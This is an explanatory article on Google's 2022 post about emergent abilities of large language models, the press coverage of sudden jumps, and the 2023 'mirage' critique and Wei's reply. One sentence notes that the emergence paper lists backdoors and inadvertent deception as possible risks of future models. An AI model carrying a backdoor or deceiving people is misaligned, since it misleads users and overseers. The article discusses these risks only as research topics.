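# Google's 2022 blog post on "emergent abilities" of large language models

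## What the November 2022 post said, and what it left out

*Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Wei and Tay, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that small language models lack and larger ones have. Jason Wei and Yi Tay, research scientists at Google, published the post on the company's research blog on 10 November 2022. It is a short public version of *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (the "emergence paper"), a sixteen-author paper by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022). That paper came out as a preprint in June 2022 and in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in August.

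The claim drew attention because, if abilities appear without warning as models grow, nobody can predict what the next model will be able to do. Critics replied in April 2023 that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the tests, and experiments on the question have continued into 2026.

### Models, scale and prompts

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits, and it gives every possible next token a probability. It can also do other jobs, such as translation, if the user phrases them as text to complete. *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a September 2022 Stanford HAI article by Wei and Rishi Bommasani, then a doctoral student at Stanford, covers nearly the same ground as the post. In its example, the user types "The Swahili translation of 'artificial intelligence'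 is" and the model completes the sentence.

The network's parameters are its adjustable numbers. Training runs a huge amount of text through the network and adjusts the parameters so that the correct next token becomes more probable. OpenAI's GPT-3, described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations). The totals in the emergence paper fit a rule of about six operations per parameter per token. For GPT-3, that is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or roughly 3 × 10²³. Researchers use "scale" for either parameter count or training compute. In 2022 the two mostly rose together, because many developers trained every size of a model family on the same amount of text.

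Average prediction error falls very regularly with scale. The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. It is zero when that probability is 1 and rises as the probability falls. A scaling law is a smooth formula for this loss. Its simplest form is L = aC⁻ᵇ, where C is training compute and a and b are constants, so every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage. Developers can fit the curve to models trained with little compute and use it to predict the loss of one trained with much more. Wei and Tay note that the trend has held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Their post is about tasks on which such extrapolation seemed to fail.

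Most of those tasks use few-shot prompting, which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) popularised in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. Without changing the model's parameters, the tester puts some solved examples into its input (typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 experiments), followed by an unsolved one for the model to complete.

### Where the idea came from

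Brown and colleagues tested eight sizes of GPT-3 on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 random problems of each kind, and accepted only exact answers. The largest model scored 100% on two-digit addition and 80.2% on three-digit addition. The next largest, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit addition and subtraction about half the time and everything else less than 10% of the time. Only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions turned up in a search of the training data, so memorisation does not explain the result.

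Wei and Tay open with this finding. They describe accuracy on multi-digit addition as flat, at roughly chance, from 100 million to 13 billion parameters, followed by a jump. That is fair for three or more digits, but not for two-digit addition, where the four largest models scored 8.9%, 11.9%, 55.5% and 100%. Accuracy on that task had already risen substantially by 13 billion parameters.

More cases came from BIG-bench, a public collection of over 200 tests that some 450 authors at 132 institutions put together. According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), written by one of those authors, performance improved gradually with model size on tasks that rest on knowledge or memorisation. It jumped at particular sizes on tasks that had several steps or used brittle metrics, which can give a nearly correct answer no credit. The suspicion that scoring contributed to the jumps therefore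 dates from about the same time as the data.

The concept was used earlier in physics. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that scientists could therefore rebuild the world from them, because at some point differences of quantity turn into differences of kind. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, applied the idea to AI. In a commentary, *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, Steinhardt (2021) warned that emergence could change machine learning systems quickly. His January 2022 essay, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, discussed Anderson's argument directly.

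In that essay Steinhardt used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in quantity, and "phase transition" only for the sharp cases. Uranium is a sharp case, since it reacts once there is enough of it, while specialisation is more continuous. Wei and colleagues adapted Steinhardt's general definition for the emergence paper but then lost the distinction by describing the typical curve of an emergent ability as a phase transition.

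### The definition and the three graphs

The post moves between the same two ideas. Its plain definition requires only that small models lack an ability and large ones have it, so an ability that improved gradually from nothing over a thousandfold increase in compute would qualify. A few paragraphs later, Wei and Tay describe emergence in prompted tasks more strongly, saying that performance "unpredictably surges" from chance level to something better once models reach a particular scale. This adds suddenness and unpredictability, which need separate evidence because a curve can be steep and still predictable, for instance from some other quantity that improves smoothly. The claim in the emergence paper is narrower. It is that nobody could have foreseen these abilities by "simply extrapolating" the performance of smaller models.

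The stronger reading is the one that spread. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) cites a survey of around 100 papers, most of which equate emergence with abilities appearing discontinuously.

The post's main evidence is three graphs that together plot accuracy against training compute for five model families: Google's LaMDA and PaLM, OpenAI's GPT-3, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla.

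On arithmetic, models score near zero until somewhere above 10²² FLOPs. Wei and colleagues report in the emergence paper that, on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 first rises above that level at 13 billion parameters (2 × 10²² FLOPs) and LaMDA at 68 billion (10²³). Accuracy can still be low at that point. In OpenAI's own tests, a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored under 10% on three-digit sums.

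The exam graph shows MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects including mathematics, history and law. The post also puts this threshold above 10²² FLOPs, but models near that level still scored at about chance. The first models to clearly beat chance were GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, Chinchilla with 70 billion and Gopher with 280 billion, at 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs. The graph has few models in between. The largest Gopher model took about forty times as much compute as the next largest, which had 7 billion parameters, so the graph cannot show whether Gopher's accuracy rose suddenly or gradually.

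The remaining test, Word in Context, requires a model to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla stayed at chance even at their largest sizes. Only PaLM with 540 billion parameters, at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, did better than chance, which is why the post gives a threshold of 10²⁴. This is probably the best of the three examples, because experts had guessed wrong about the cause of the failure. Brown and colleagues had suspected GPT-3's architecture or training objective and proposed a bidirectional design (one that uses the text on both sides of a word) as a remedy, but PaLM succeeded without one.

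### A technique that only large models can use

Wei and Tay also apply the word "emergent" to ways of prompting. Their example is chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The tester adds the working to each solved example in a few-shot prompt. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the prompt includes the step 5 + 6 = 11 before the answer. The model then gets a new problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. It answered 27 when the example gave only a final answer, but when the example included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

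With chain of thought, the largest PaLM solved 57% of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The post gives that figure in its text, and Wei, Wang and colleagues give the exact score without chain of thought, 17.9%. The table lists their GSM8K scores beside the compute totals from the emergence paper.

| Model | Training FLOPs | Answer only | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, 8 billion parameters | 7 × 10²¹ | 3.2% | 1.6% |
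| LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The authors called the technique emergent because it hurts most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Someone who had tried it only on small models would have had good reason to drop it. Small models wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and mid-sized models also made mistakes. When asked how many 6-inch pieces could be cut from a 4-foot wire, PaLM with 62 billion parameters multiplied 4 by 6 and got 24, while PaLM with 540 billion converted feet to inches first and got 8. Writing the steps before the answer also matters. When Wei, Wang and colleagues had the largest LaMDA print a row of dots instead of reasoning, or give its reasoning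 after the answer, it did about as well as with no reasoning at all.

It is unclear exactly where the threshold lies. In the post, Wei and Tay describe a substantial gain at 10²⁴ FLOPs, while the Stanford HAI article gives the critical size as 10²² and the emergence paper gives it as 10²³. The PaLM rows fit 10²³ best, since chain of thought still lowered the score slightly at 3.7 × 10²² and had tripled it by 2.9 × 10²³. Abilities can also emerge in much smaller models. In the emergence paper, a written scratchpad for adding eight-digit numbers starts to help at 40 million parameters.

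Wei and Tay conclude that researchers may not know everything existing models can do, because developers do not explicitly train these abilities into models. This conclusion does not depend on where the threshold lies. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly notes that researchers can find simple techniques that sharply improve a model on certain tasks long after its training has ended.

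### Caveats that stayed in the paper

Wei and Tay write of the three graphs that "no model showed smooth improvement in behavior on any of these tasks". This statement is about accuracy, and the post never mentions that a different score might give a different curve, though it refers readers to the paper for details. Wei, Tay and their colleagues had examined that possibility a few months earlier.

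Exact match, the score for many of these tasks, gives 1 for a fully correct answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer to a sum a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a bigger model gives it 1 in 100. Both will almost certainly answer wrongly and score 0, although the cross-entropy loss on the correct answer (in natural logarithms) is 6.9 for the small model and 4.6 for the bigger one. In the emergence paper, Wei and colleagues warned that using exact match on long answers may make small, compounding improvements look like emergence. They then measured the loss of LaMDA models on six BIG-bench tasks, three with written answers, including an arithmetic task, and three with multiple-choice answers. On all six, the loss improved in small models whose scores were still close to chance.

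But they considered this explanation incomplete. Accuracy also jumps on classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly correct. On three tasks with written answers, they tried scores that give partial credit, such as BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text, and those scores jumped too. The loss curves also bend at the point where the written answers start to be correct.

This defence is most interesting on the multiple-choice tasks, where the loss at first fell for right and wrong options alike, and the two separated only at the scale where accuracy rose. A model that assigns a higher probability to every option has improved in a sense, but has not yet learned which option is correct. However, one of these three tasks had only 32 questions, and "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" admitted that none of its analysis explained the jumps or let anyone predict where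 they would occur. Critics took the metric argument much further in 2023.

Two of the co-authors sorted all 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand to decide which were emergent. The emergence paper acknowledges that the definition is "potentially subjective", since it depends on what counts as near-random. They listed 25 tasks that emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA, and separately listed those that emerged with PaLM. Nearly 60 tasks improved smoothly, including several versions of "simple arithmetic". The authors were surprised that arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share of emergent tasks overall, a finding that sits oddly with the post's choice of addition as its leading example.

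The scale at which an ability appears can also change. Wei and Tay do mention that thresholds differ between tasks and models, and they close by asking whether better architectures or training could unlock abilities without more scale. The paper already had evidence that something other than scale could. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance where LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, although it had used less training compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggested that the reasons might be better training data, with more code and more languages, and a different way of encoding digits, but training was too expensive for anyone to test each difference separately. Thresholds for instruction following changed too. One team found that fine-tuning on written instructions helped only models of 68 billion parameters or more, and another soon got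 similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design. Later small models went further still. The thresholds reported in 2022 therefore describe the models of 2022, and Wei and colleagues say they did not intend to show that an ability requires a specific scale.

The post also doesn't discuss risk. The Stanford HAI article asks whether new risks might emerge along with new abilities. The emergence paper has a section on risk, which covers bias, toxicity and memorised training data in existing models, and backdoors, inadvertent deception and harmful content in future ones. The authors add that work on emergent abilities gives people an incentive to build larger models. The post's closing questions concern only the causes of emergence, more efficient ways to achieve it, and new applications.

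## How the press reported sudden jumps, 2022 to April 2023

The Economist described "new capabilities their creators had not expected" in foundation models four days before Wei and colleagues posted their preprint on emergence. Its briefing of 11 June 2022, *Huge “foundation models” are turbo-charging AI progress*, gave arithmetic and programming as examples. Engineers design a pocket calculator to add, but GPT-3 could add 17 and 83 as a side-effect of learning patterns in text. The magazine explained that GPT-3 could program because its training data included a large part of the internet, which contains a lot of code.

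The reporting mixes two kinds of surprise. GPT-3's predecessor had lacked these skills, and nobody had designed GPT-3 to have them. Both can be true of the same skill, but each needs its own evidence.

Both ideas came from the paper. In the TechTalks article *AI scientists are studying the “emergent” abilities of large language models* (22 August 2022), paper co-author Rishi Bommasani repeated the paper's definition and added that emergent abilities are much harder to predict than those that improve smoothly. The article also quoted a passage in which Wei and colleagues call the abilities unpredictable in another sense, because training does not explicitly include the tasks.

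### Who cited the post, and who cited the list

Few publications mentioned the November post directly. ArnoldIT's *Ah, Emergent Behavior* (2022), a commentator's blog entry of 28 December, called the post "slightly less turgid" than the paper. Virtualization Review's *'Emergent Abilities'* (2023) made the clearest mention in the trade press, citing the post by title on 21 April, after a television programme had made the subject famous. The larger outlets interviewed researchers or used other material by the people who wrote the post.

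There is no good evidence that the post, as distinct from the paper, shaped what the public heard. Wei and Bommasani had already explained the paper in plain language in the Stanford HAI article. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as the post, which gave newsrooms a separate reason to ask what language models could unexpectedly do.

Soon after the post, Wei published a list that spread more widely. *137 emergent abilities of large language models* takes 67 entries from BIG-bench and 51 from the exam benchmark MMLU. The other 19 are seven tasks from individual papers and twelve prompting techniques. The total depends heavily on how one counts. The post treats MMLU as one test with one graph, but the list counts each subject as a separate ability, so marketing, virology and "Miscellaneous" each add one. Wei credits 44 of the 51 MMLU entries to the same model, Chinchilla with 70 billion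 parameters, so those 44 may well reflect a single improvement.

Wei and Tay had asked in the post whether further scaling would produce new abilities, but Wei wrote in the list that it "would unlock even more emergent abilities". The Decoder's *Hidden abilities of large language models* quoted that sentence, asked in its headline whether emergence was the norm, and suggested that so many cases together might point to a qualitative leap. The number of cases is weak support for that idea, because 118 of the 137 come from two collections of tests.

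### Quanta's film quiz

Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (16 March 2023) opens with a BIG-bench task in which a model must name a film from a row of emojis. One of the simplest models answered that the movie was about "a man who is a man who is a man". Mid-sized models guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex one correctly answered *Finding Nemo*.

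Quanta wrote that language models could produce "hundreds" of emergent abilities, more than anyone had counted. Bommasani had helped compile a list of dozens, and Wei had counted 137. BIG-bench's organisers found rapid, dramatic jumps, which they called breakthroughs, on roughly ten of its 204 tasks, or about 5%.

The gap between those ten tasks and the 67 that Wei took from the same benchmark matters more than the exaggeration. The two groups may have compared different models, but much of the gap probably exists because Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence is easier to satisfy than a test for dramatic jumps. If so, many abilities on Wei's list meet that definition without being especially sudden.

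The article included important caveats. Ethan Dyer, a Google computer scientist who helped to organise BIG-bench, and colleagues turned the film quiz, the article's opening example, into a multiple-choice test. Accuracy then rose more gradually with model size, so changing the form of the answer had removed much of the jump. Quanta also reported that smaller models could show some of the abilities if their training data was good enough. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought nobody could yet tell whether large models learn something fundamentally new or merely pick up rules of thumb that smaller models cannot learn.

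The article also discussed risk. Deep Ganguli of the AI company Anthropic described social biases that appear abruptly as models grow, and said that simply telling a model not to rely on stereotypes had reduced these biases.

Elsewhere Quanta used "emergent" more loosely. Its example was a DeepMind engineer who had prompted ChatGPT to act like a Linux terminal and compute the first ten prime numbers. The article gives no result for a smaller model, so the example shows only that the ability surprised people.

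A day later, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) recommended the article in a one-sentence link-blog entry. He called it a "fact" that models gain emergent abilities at certain sizes and left out caveats such as the multiple-choice result.

### The 60 Minutes broadcast

On 16 April 2023, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a long report on Google's work on AI. Correspondent Scott Pelley called "emergent properties" the most mysterious of the issues discussed, according to the CBS News transcript, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* "Some AI systems are teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have," he told viewers. As an example, he said a Google program had adapted on its own after someone prompted it in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know".

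James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, then said that after very little prompting in Bengali "it can now translate all of Bengali", and that Google was trying to reach a thousand languages. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, then described AI as a "black box", saying its developers cannot quite tell why it gives a particular answer, although they have some ideas. The edited broadcast has no question between the two remarks, so it is unclear whether Pichai was talking about Bengali. When Pelley asked why Google had "turned it loose on society" without fully understanding it, Pichai replied, "I don't think we fully understand how a human mind works either."

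Nobody in this exchange compared the program with a smaller one. Earlier in the same broadcast, Pelley had passed on Manyika's explanation that Google's chatbot Bard had "read most everything on the internet", which would almost certainly include text in a language with about a quarter of a billion speakers.

Researchers objected within days. BuzzFeed News identified the program as PaLM, and CBS confirmed this to The Daily Beast. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed to Google's paper on PaLM, which puts Bengali at 0.026% of the training data. The Daily Beast gives the amount as roughly 194 million tokens, which is close to that share of the 780-billion-token dataset and enough text to fill hundreds of books. Mitchell said a Bengali prompt simply leads such a model to "slide into what it knows of Bengali".

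Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, challenged Manyika's half of the claim, asking what "all of Bengali" meant and how Google had tested it. In AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023), Bender also called Pichai's comparison with the human mind a "rhetorical sleight of hand", because Pelley had asked why a company would release a system it did not understand, and companies do not release people. Bender told BuzzFeed News that talk of mysterious properties makes AI harder to regulate because it shifts responsibility from companies to their systems.

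CBS did not comment on the record to BuzzFeed News. The CBS transcript has an editor's note about matching the text to the video, but no correction about Bengali.

Jason Post, a Google spokesperson, told BuzzFeed News that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. He said that PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but that Google had not trained it to translate or answer questions, and that it "learned these emergent capabilities on its own".

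This is a much weaker claim than Pelley's, and Google had made it before. At the company's developer conference in May 2022, Pichai (2022) showed PaLM two Bengali questions with answers in Bengali and English, then asked it new ones in Bengali. PaLM correctly named the national song of Bangladesh. Pichai said this was not that surprising, because one would expect such content to exist in Bengali. PaLM also answered a question about popular pizza toppings in New York. Pichai was impressed that nobody had explicitly taught PaLM to translate, and that it had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English".

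### Bengali in PaLM's training data

The statement about parallel sentences was wrong. A month after the broadcast, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) reported in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* that they had searched PaLM's training data for accidentally included translations. Cherry and Foster worked at Google. The team used software to label the language of each token, picked out passages that mixed English with one of 44 other languages, and looked in them for pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning. They found more than 30 million pairs, including 43,046 for Bengali and English. Automatic matching makes mistakes, but almost every match would have to be wrong for "never" to be true.

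Post's version is harder to judge. Post was right in the sense that Google had not set out to train PaLM on translation. To see how much the accidental translations in the training data mattered, Briakou and colleagues trained small versions of PaLM with and without them, then scored the models' output by its overlap with a reference text (BLEU). For translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, without solved examples in the prompt, removing the translations cut a 1-billion-parameter model's score from 12.5 to 5.1. An 8-billion-parameter model's score fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. The larger model depended much less on having seen translations, which gives "on its own" some support. Nobody repeated the experiment at PaLM's full size of 540 billion parameters.

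The same paper helps answer Bender's question about testing. The team had the full PaLM translate 1,012 sentences from English Wikipedia into Bengali. When the prompt named the languages in English and contained no solved examples, PaLM wrote in the right language only 66.5% of the time. With five examples, it always wrote in Bengali, and its score on chrF, a 0-to-100 measure of character overlap, rose from 27.8 to 47.2. Manyika was right that a little prompting made a big difference, but much of the difference came from getting PaLM to write in Bengali at all. Translations into French scored 70.7 under the same conditions. Scores for different languages are not strictly comparable, but "all of Bengali" was clearly too strong a claim.

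Bengali translation may even be emergent in the original sense. For the group of 29 less common languages that includes Bengali, the average BLEU score for translation into English with five examples was 0.8 at 1 billion parameters, 6.6 at 8 billion and 35.4 at 540 billion. The two smaller models were also trained on much less text, so size may not explain the whole difference, and three points are too few to show whether the rise was sudden. But an ability can clearly be almost absent in small models even when the training data contains both the language and examples of the task.

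### From "absent in smaller models" to "never taught"

The graphs in the post are evidence only about the first of these, because they don't show what the training data contained. But some of the post's wording leans towards the second, as when Wei and Tay write that models acquire chain-of-thought reasoning "without being explicitly trained to do so".

The word "explicitly" is important because developers explicitly train a language model to do little except predict the next token. Nearly everything a model can do, even a small one, is therefore not explicitly taught. Without that word, the sentence seems to describe a machine that learns things it has never encountered.

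US senator Chris Murphy made a similar claim three weeks before *60 Minutes*. He tweeted that ChatGPT had learned advanced chemistry without being programmed to, and that it had "decided to teach itself" (Gizmodo, 2023). Timnit Gebru, another former co-lead of Google's ethics team, asked him not to spread misinformation.

TIME's April 2023 glossary, *The A to Z of Artificial Intelligence*, used a similar meaning, describing emergent capabilities as unexpected behaviours of an AI system that were "not programmed into it by its creators". The entry links them to more computing power and data, but its definition drops the requirement that smaller models lack them. Virtualization Review printed the emergence paper's full definition but misdated the paper to 2020. The article's headline was about models that "Learn Stuff They Shouldn't Know", and it repeated the claim that Google's model had taught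 itself a new language, days after Mitchell's correction.

Some coverage kept the two meanings apart. The Economist's *Large, creative AI models will transform lives and labour markets*, written around the time of the broadcast, cites Wei's count of 137 and explains that the abilities "are not magic". The magazine wrote that they are all represented in some form in the training data or the prompt, but become apparent only once a model is large enough. That is close to what the evidence on Bengali shows. The magazine was less careful with one of its examples, that GPT-4 passed the American bar exam, which the "slightly smaller" GPT-3.5 had failed. OpenAI had not published the details of GPT-4, as the article acknowledged, so nobody outside the company could tell how much of the improvement came from size.

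## The "mirage" critique of 2023 and the reply to it

Twelve days after the *60 Minutes* broadcast, three computer scientists at Stanford University, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), posted the preprint *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that most of the reported jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. NeurIPS (2023), a leading machine learning conference, gave the paper an outstanding paper award that December. In an AIhub interview, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), Brando Miranda said the work began in a class that Miranda and Rylan Schaeffer were taking. The professors discussed emergent abilities, and the two were not satisfied with the answers to their questions.

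"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" defines emergent abilities as "sharp and unpredictable changes in model outputs" as models grow. It therefore challenges the post's statement that performance "unpredictably surges". It doesn't dispute that large models can do things small ones cannot, and an ability that grew gradually from nothing would still fit Wei and Tay's plain definition.

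### How a smooth improvement can look like a jump

The argument assumes a scaling law in which the cross-entropy loss per token falls with the number of parameters N as (N/c)ᵅ, where c is a constant and α is negative. The probability p of the correct token is e^(−loss), so as the loss falls smoothly towards zero, p rises smoothly towards 1.

Suppose the answer has L tokens, such as the digits of a sum, and the tester uses exact match. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of getting all of them right is pᴸ. The tester could instead use token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. If the model writes the right number of tokens, the distance averages about L(1 − p). For an answer of five tokens, the two scores compare as follows.

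| Chance p that a token is correct | Loss per token | Exact match (p⁵) | Expected wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.03% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95% | 0.05 |

When p rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the model makes 1.5 fewer errors per answer, but exact match rises only from 0.03% to 3%, which looks flat on a graph that runs from 0 to 100%. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model again makes 1.5 fewer errors per answer, but exact match rises by 30 percentage points.

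A small test makes the flat part of the curve look flatter. If a model's true accuracy is 3% and the test has 20 questions, the model has a 54% chance of scoring zero. At a true accuracy of 0.03%, it would probably score zero even on a 1,000-question test. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a problem of resolution, since a 20-question test has no possible score between 0 and 5%.

These two effects make the curve steep, but not necessarily sudden. If the loss halved with every tenfold increase in parameters, and one model had p = 0.5, the next two would have 0.71 and 0.84, and exact match would rise from 3% to 18% to 42% over a hundredfold increase in size. That rise looks sudden only if few models in between are tested, which is why Schaeffer and colleagues also blame the small number of large models. The four GPT-3 models they could use had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so the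 last step was a 26-fold increase.

### Rescoring GPT-3 and LaMDA

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the GPT-3 family, including versions that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The models had to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped as the models got larger. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement was gradual. As the formulas predict, accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, while the number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length.

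Next they kept accuracy as the score and generated more test questions. With the larger test, every model did better than chance on both tasks, so the ability had not been entirely absent from the small models. But a random guess at the sum of two four-digit numbers is right far less than once in a thousand tries, so a model can beat chance and still be useless at addition. Four model sizes are also too few to show convincingly that a curve is smooth.

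Most of the other model families were closed to outsiders, so the team analysed published BIG-bench results for its second test. They used a score from the benchmark's organisers that divides the total change in performance by the typical change from one model size to the next, so one large jump among small changes gives a high score. At most five of 39 metrics showed possible emergence. Wei's hand-labelled cases used only four metrics, and more than 92% of them used exact match or multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise.

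The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it would mean little if those two metrics were also used for most of the tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues do point out that BIG-bench often applies several metrics to the same task, and that the others showed no emergence. Their direct comparison on LaMDA, whose outputs were public, is better evidence. They took tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, which is based on the probabilities a model assigns to the options. The jumps disappeared. For a question with two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct one. If that probability goes from 0.30 to 0.45 to 0.55, the multiple-choice grade goes from 0 to 0 to 1, but the Brier score improves steadily from 0.49 to 0.30 to 0.20. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models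 from the Loss Perspective* (2024), however, later reported a tipping point that remained under the Brier score.

Finally, the team tried to create jumps in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got similar curves from networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only if every character in a set was right. Miranda described this to AIhub as an intervention, because the team changed one variable and the jump appeared. The experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created all the jumps in language models, since a real one could look the same.

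### What the formulas leave out

Token errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. In an appendix they introduce one step of the derivation as an approximation that "would make most mathematicians cry". They defend their mathematical model by saying that its curves resemble the published ones. That is reasonable for an illustration, but the independence assumption matters a lot for prediction, because the average number of errors doesn't determine how many answers are correct. A language model could get half of its five-digit sums entirely right and every digit of the other half wrong. Its average p would be 0.5 and it would make 2.5 errors per answer on average, exactly as in the table's second row, but its exact-match score would be 50% rather than the 3% the formula gives.

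The argument about multiple choice also has a gap. A grade of 0 or 1 produces a step on a single question, but a benchmark averages over many. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, defines this kind of score as the probability that some continuous quantity exceeds a threshold. If the questions vary in difficulty, a growing model will cross their thresholds at different sizes, and average accuracy will climb gradually. The average jumps only if the model crosses many thresholds at about the same size, perhaps because the questions are near-copies of one another or all depend on one skill. The metric is therefore only part of the explanation for a jump. A simultaneous crossing would be especially surprising on a test as varied as MMLU.

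The assumption that loss falls smoothly is also uncertain, because scaling laws describe average loss over a huge amount of text, and loss on a particular task may behave differently. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a rival explanation in which the scaling law itself bends at certain model sizes, so some emergent abilities are real. They accept that both explanations could be true.

### Wei's reply

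Jason Wei, who had moved to OpenAI, answered the critics later in 2023 in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepted that some jumps become smooth under another metric but thought they still mattered, because people want an exact answer for many tasks. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei thought partial credit would be unhelpful and any way of assigning it would be arbitrary.

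Token edit distance is a strange measure of closeness for numbers. If each digit is a token, 399 is three corrections away from 400, while 900 is only one away. But Miranda told AIhub that schools give partial credit to a student who forgets to carry a one, and nobody concludes from one such mistake that the student can't do mathematics.

A stronger version of Wei's point concerns long tasks. *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a December 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory, compares emergence to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The post accepts the Stanford mathematics but concludes that not all emergence is a mirage, because much real work requires getting many steps in a row right. In a 100-step task, per-step success rates of 95%, 99% and 99.9% give overall success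 rates of about 0.6%, 37% and 90%. For such tasks pᴸ, the chance of getting all L steps right, describes how useful the system is and is not an arbitrary choice of metric.

None of this settles whether anyone could have predicted the jumps. Wei proposed a fair test. Starting from the loss and accuracy of several small models, one would extrapolate the loss to a large model and convert it into a prediction of exact-match accuracy. Wei wrote that a smooth metric that made this possible would be "very significant", but had seen no substantial evidence of one. I think the best objection to the mirage paper is that Schaeffer and colleagues didn't make such a prediction either. They rescored outputs from existing models, and a curve that is smooth in hindsight is much weaker evidence of predictability than a forecast.

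In *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that testers had picked accuracy before they knew anything about emergence, while the critics picked edit distance as a replacement afterwards to remove a known jump. Another replied that partial credit is a natural idea and that the Brier score is about as natural as a multiple-choice grade. That commenter also made the testable prediction that progress on most benchmarks would continue to look gradual under these two metrics. About two and a half years after the paper, a sceptic in the thread was still asking what the new metrics had successfully predicted. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced part of the difficulty of predicting capabilities to multiple-choice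 tests, where a forecaster must predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

Wei also denied that smoother metrics always remove the jump. On a BIG-bench task of transcription into the International Phonetic Alphabet, even the cross-entropy loss has a large kink. Wei added that several metrics with partial credit jump at the same threshold as exact match, a defence the emergence paper had already used. The final version of the mirage paper weakens that second point, because some partial-credit metrics can still give good answers very low scores. BLEU, for instance, multiplies the overlap of single words by that of two-, three- and four-word sequences, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no four-word sequence. The kink in the loss is harder to dismiss, since the Stanford argument relies on loss being smooth.

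Wei pointed to tasks on which accuracy falls over several model sizes and then shoots up. These are a further problem for the critique, because in the simple model accuracy, pᴸ, cannot fall while p rises. If accuracy really fell, either p fell too or the errors became distributed differently, and changing the metric would not restore a steady improvement in p. Such a curve need not be sudden, but anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted the wrong direction.

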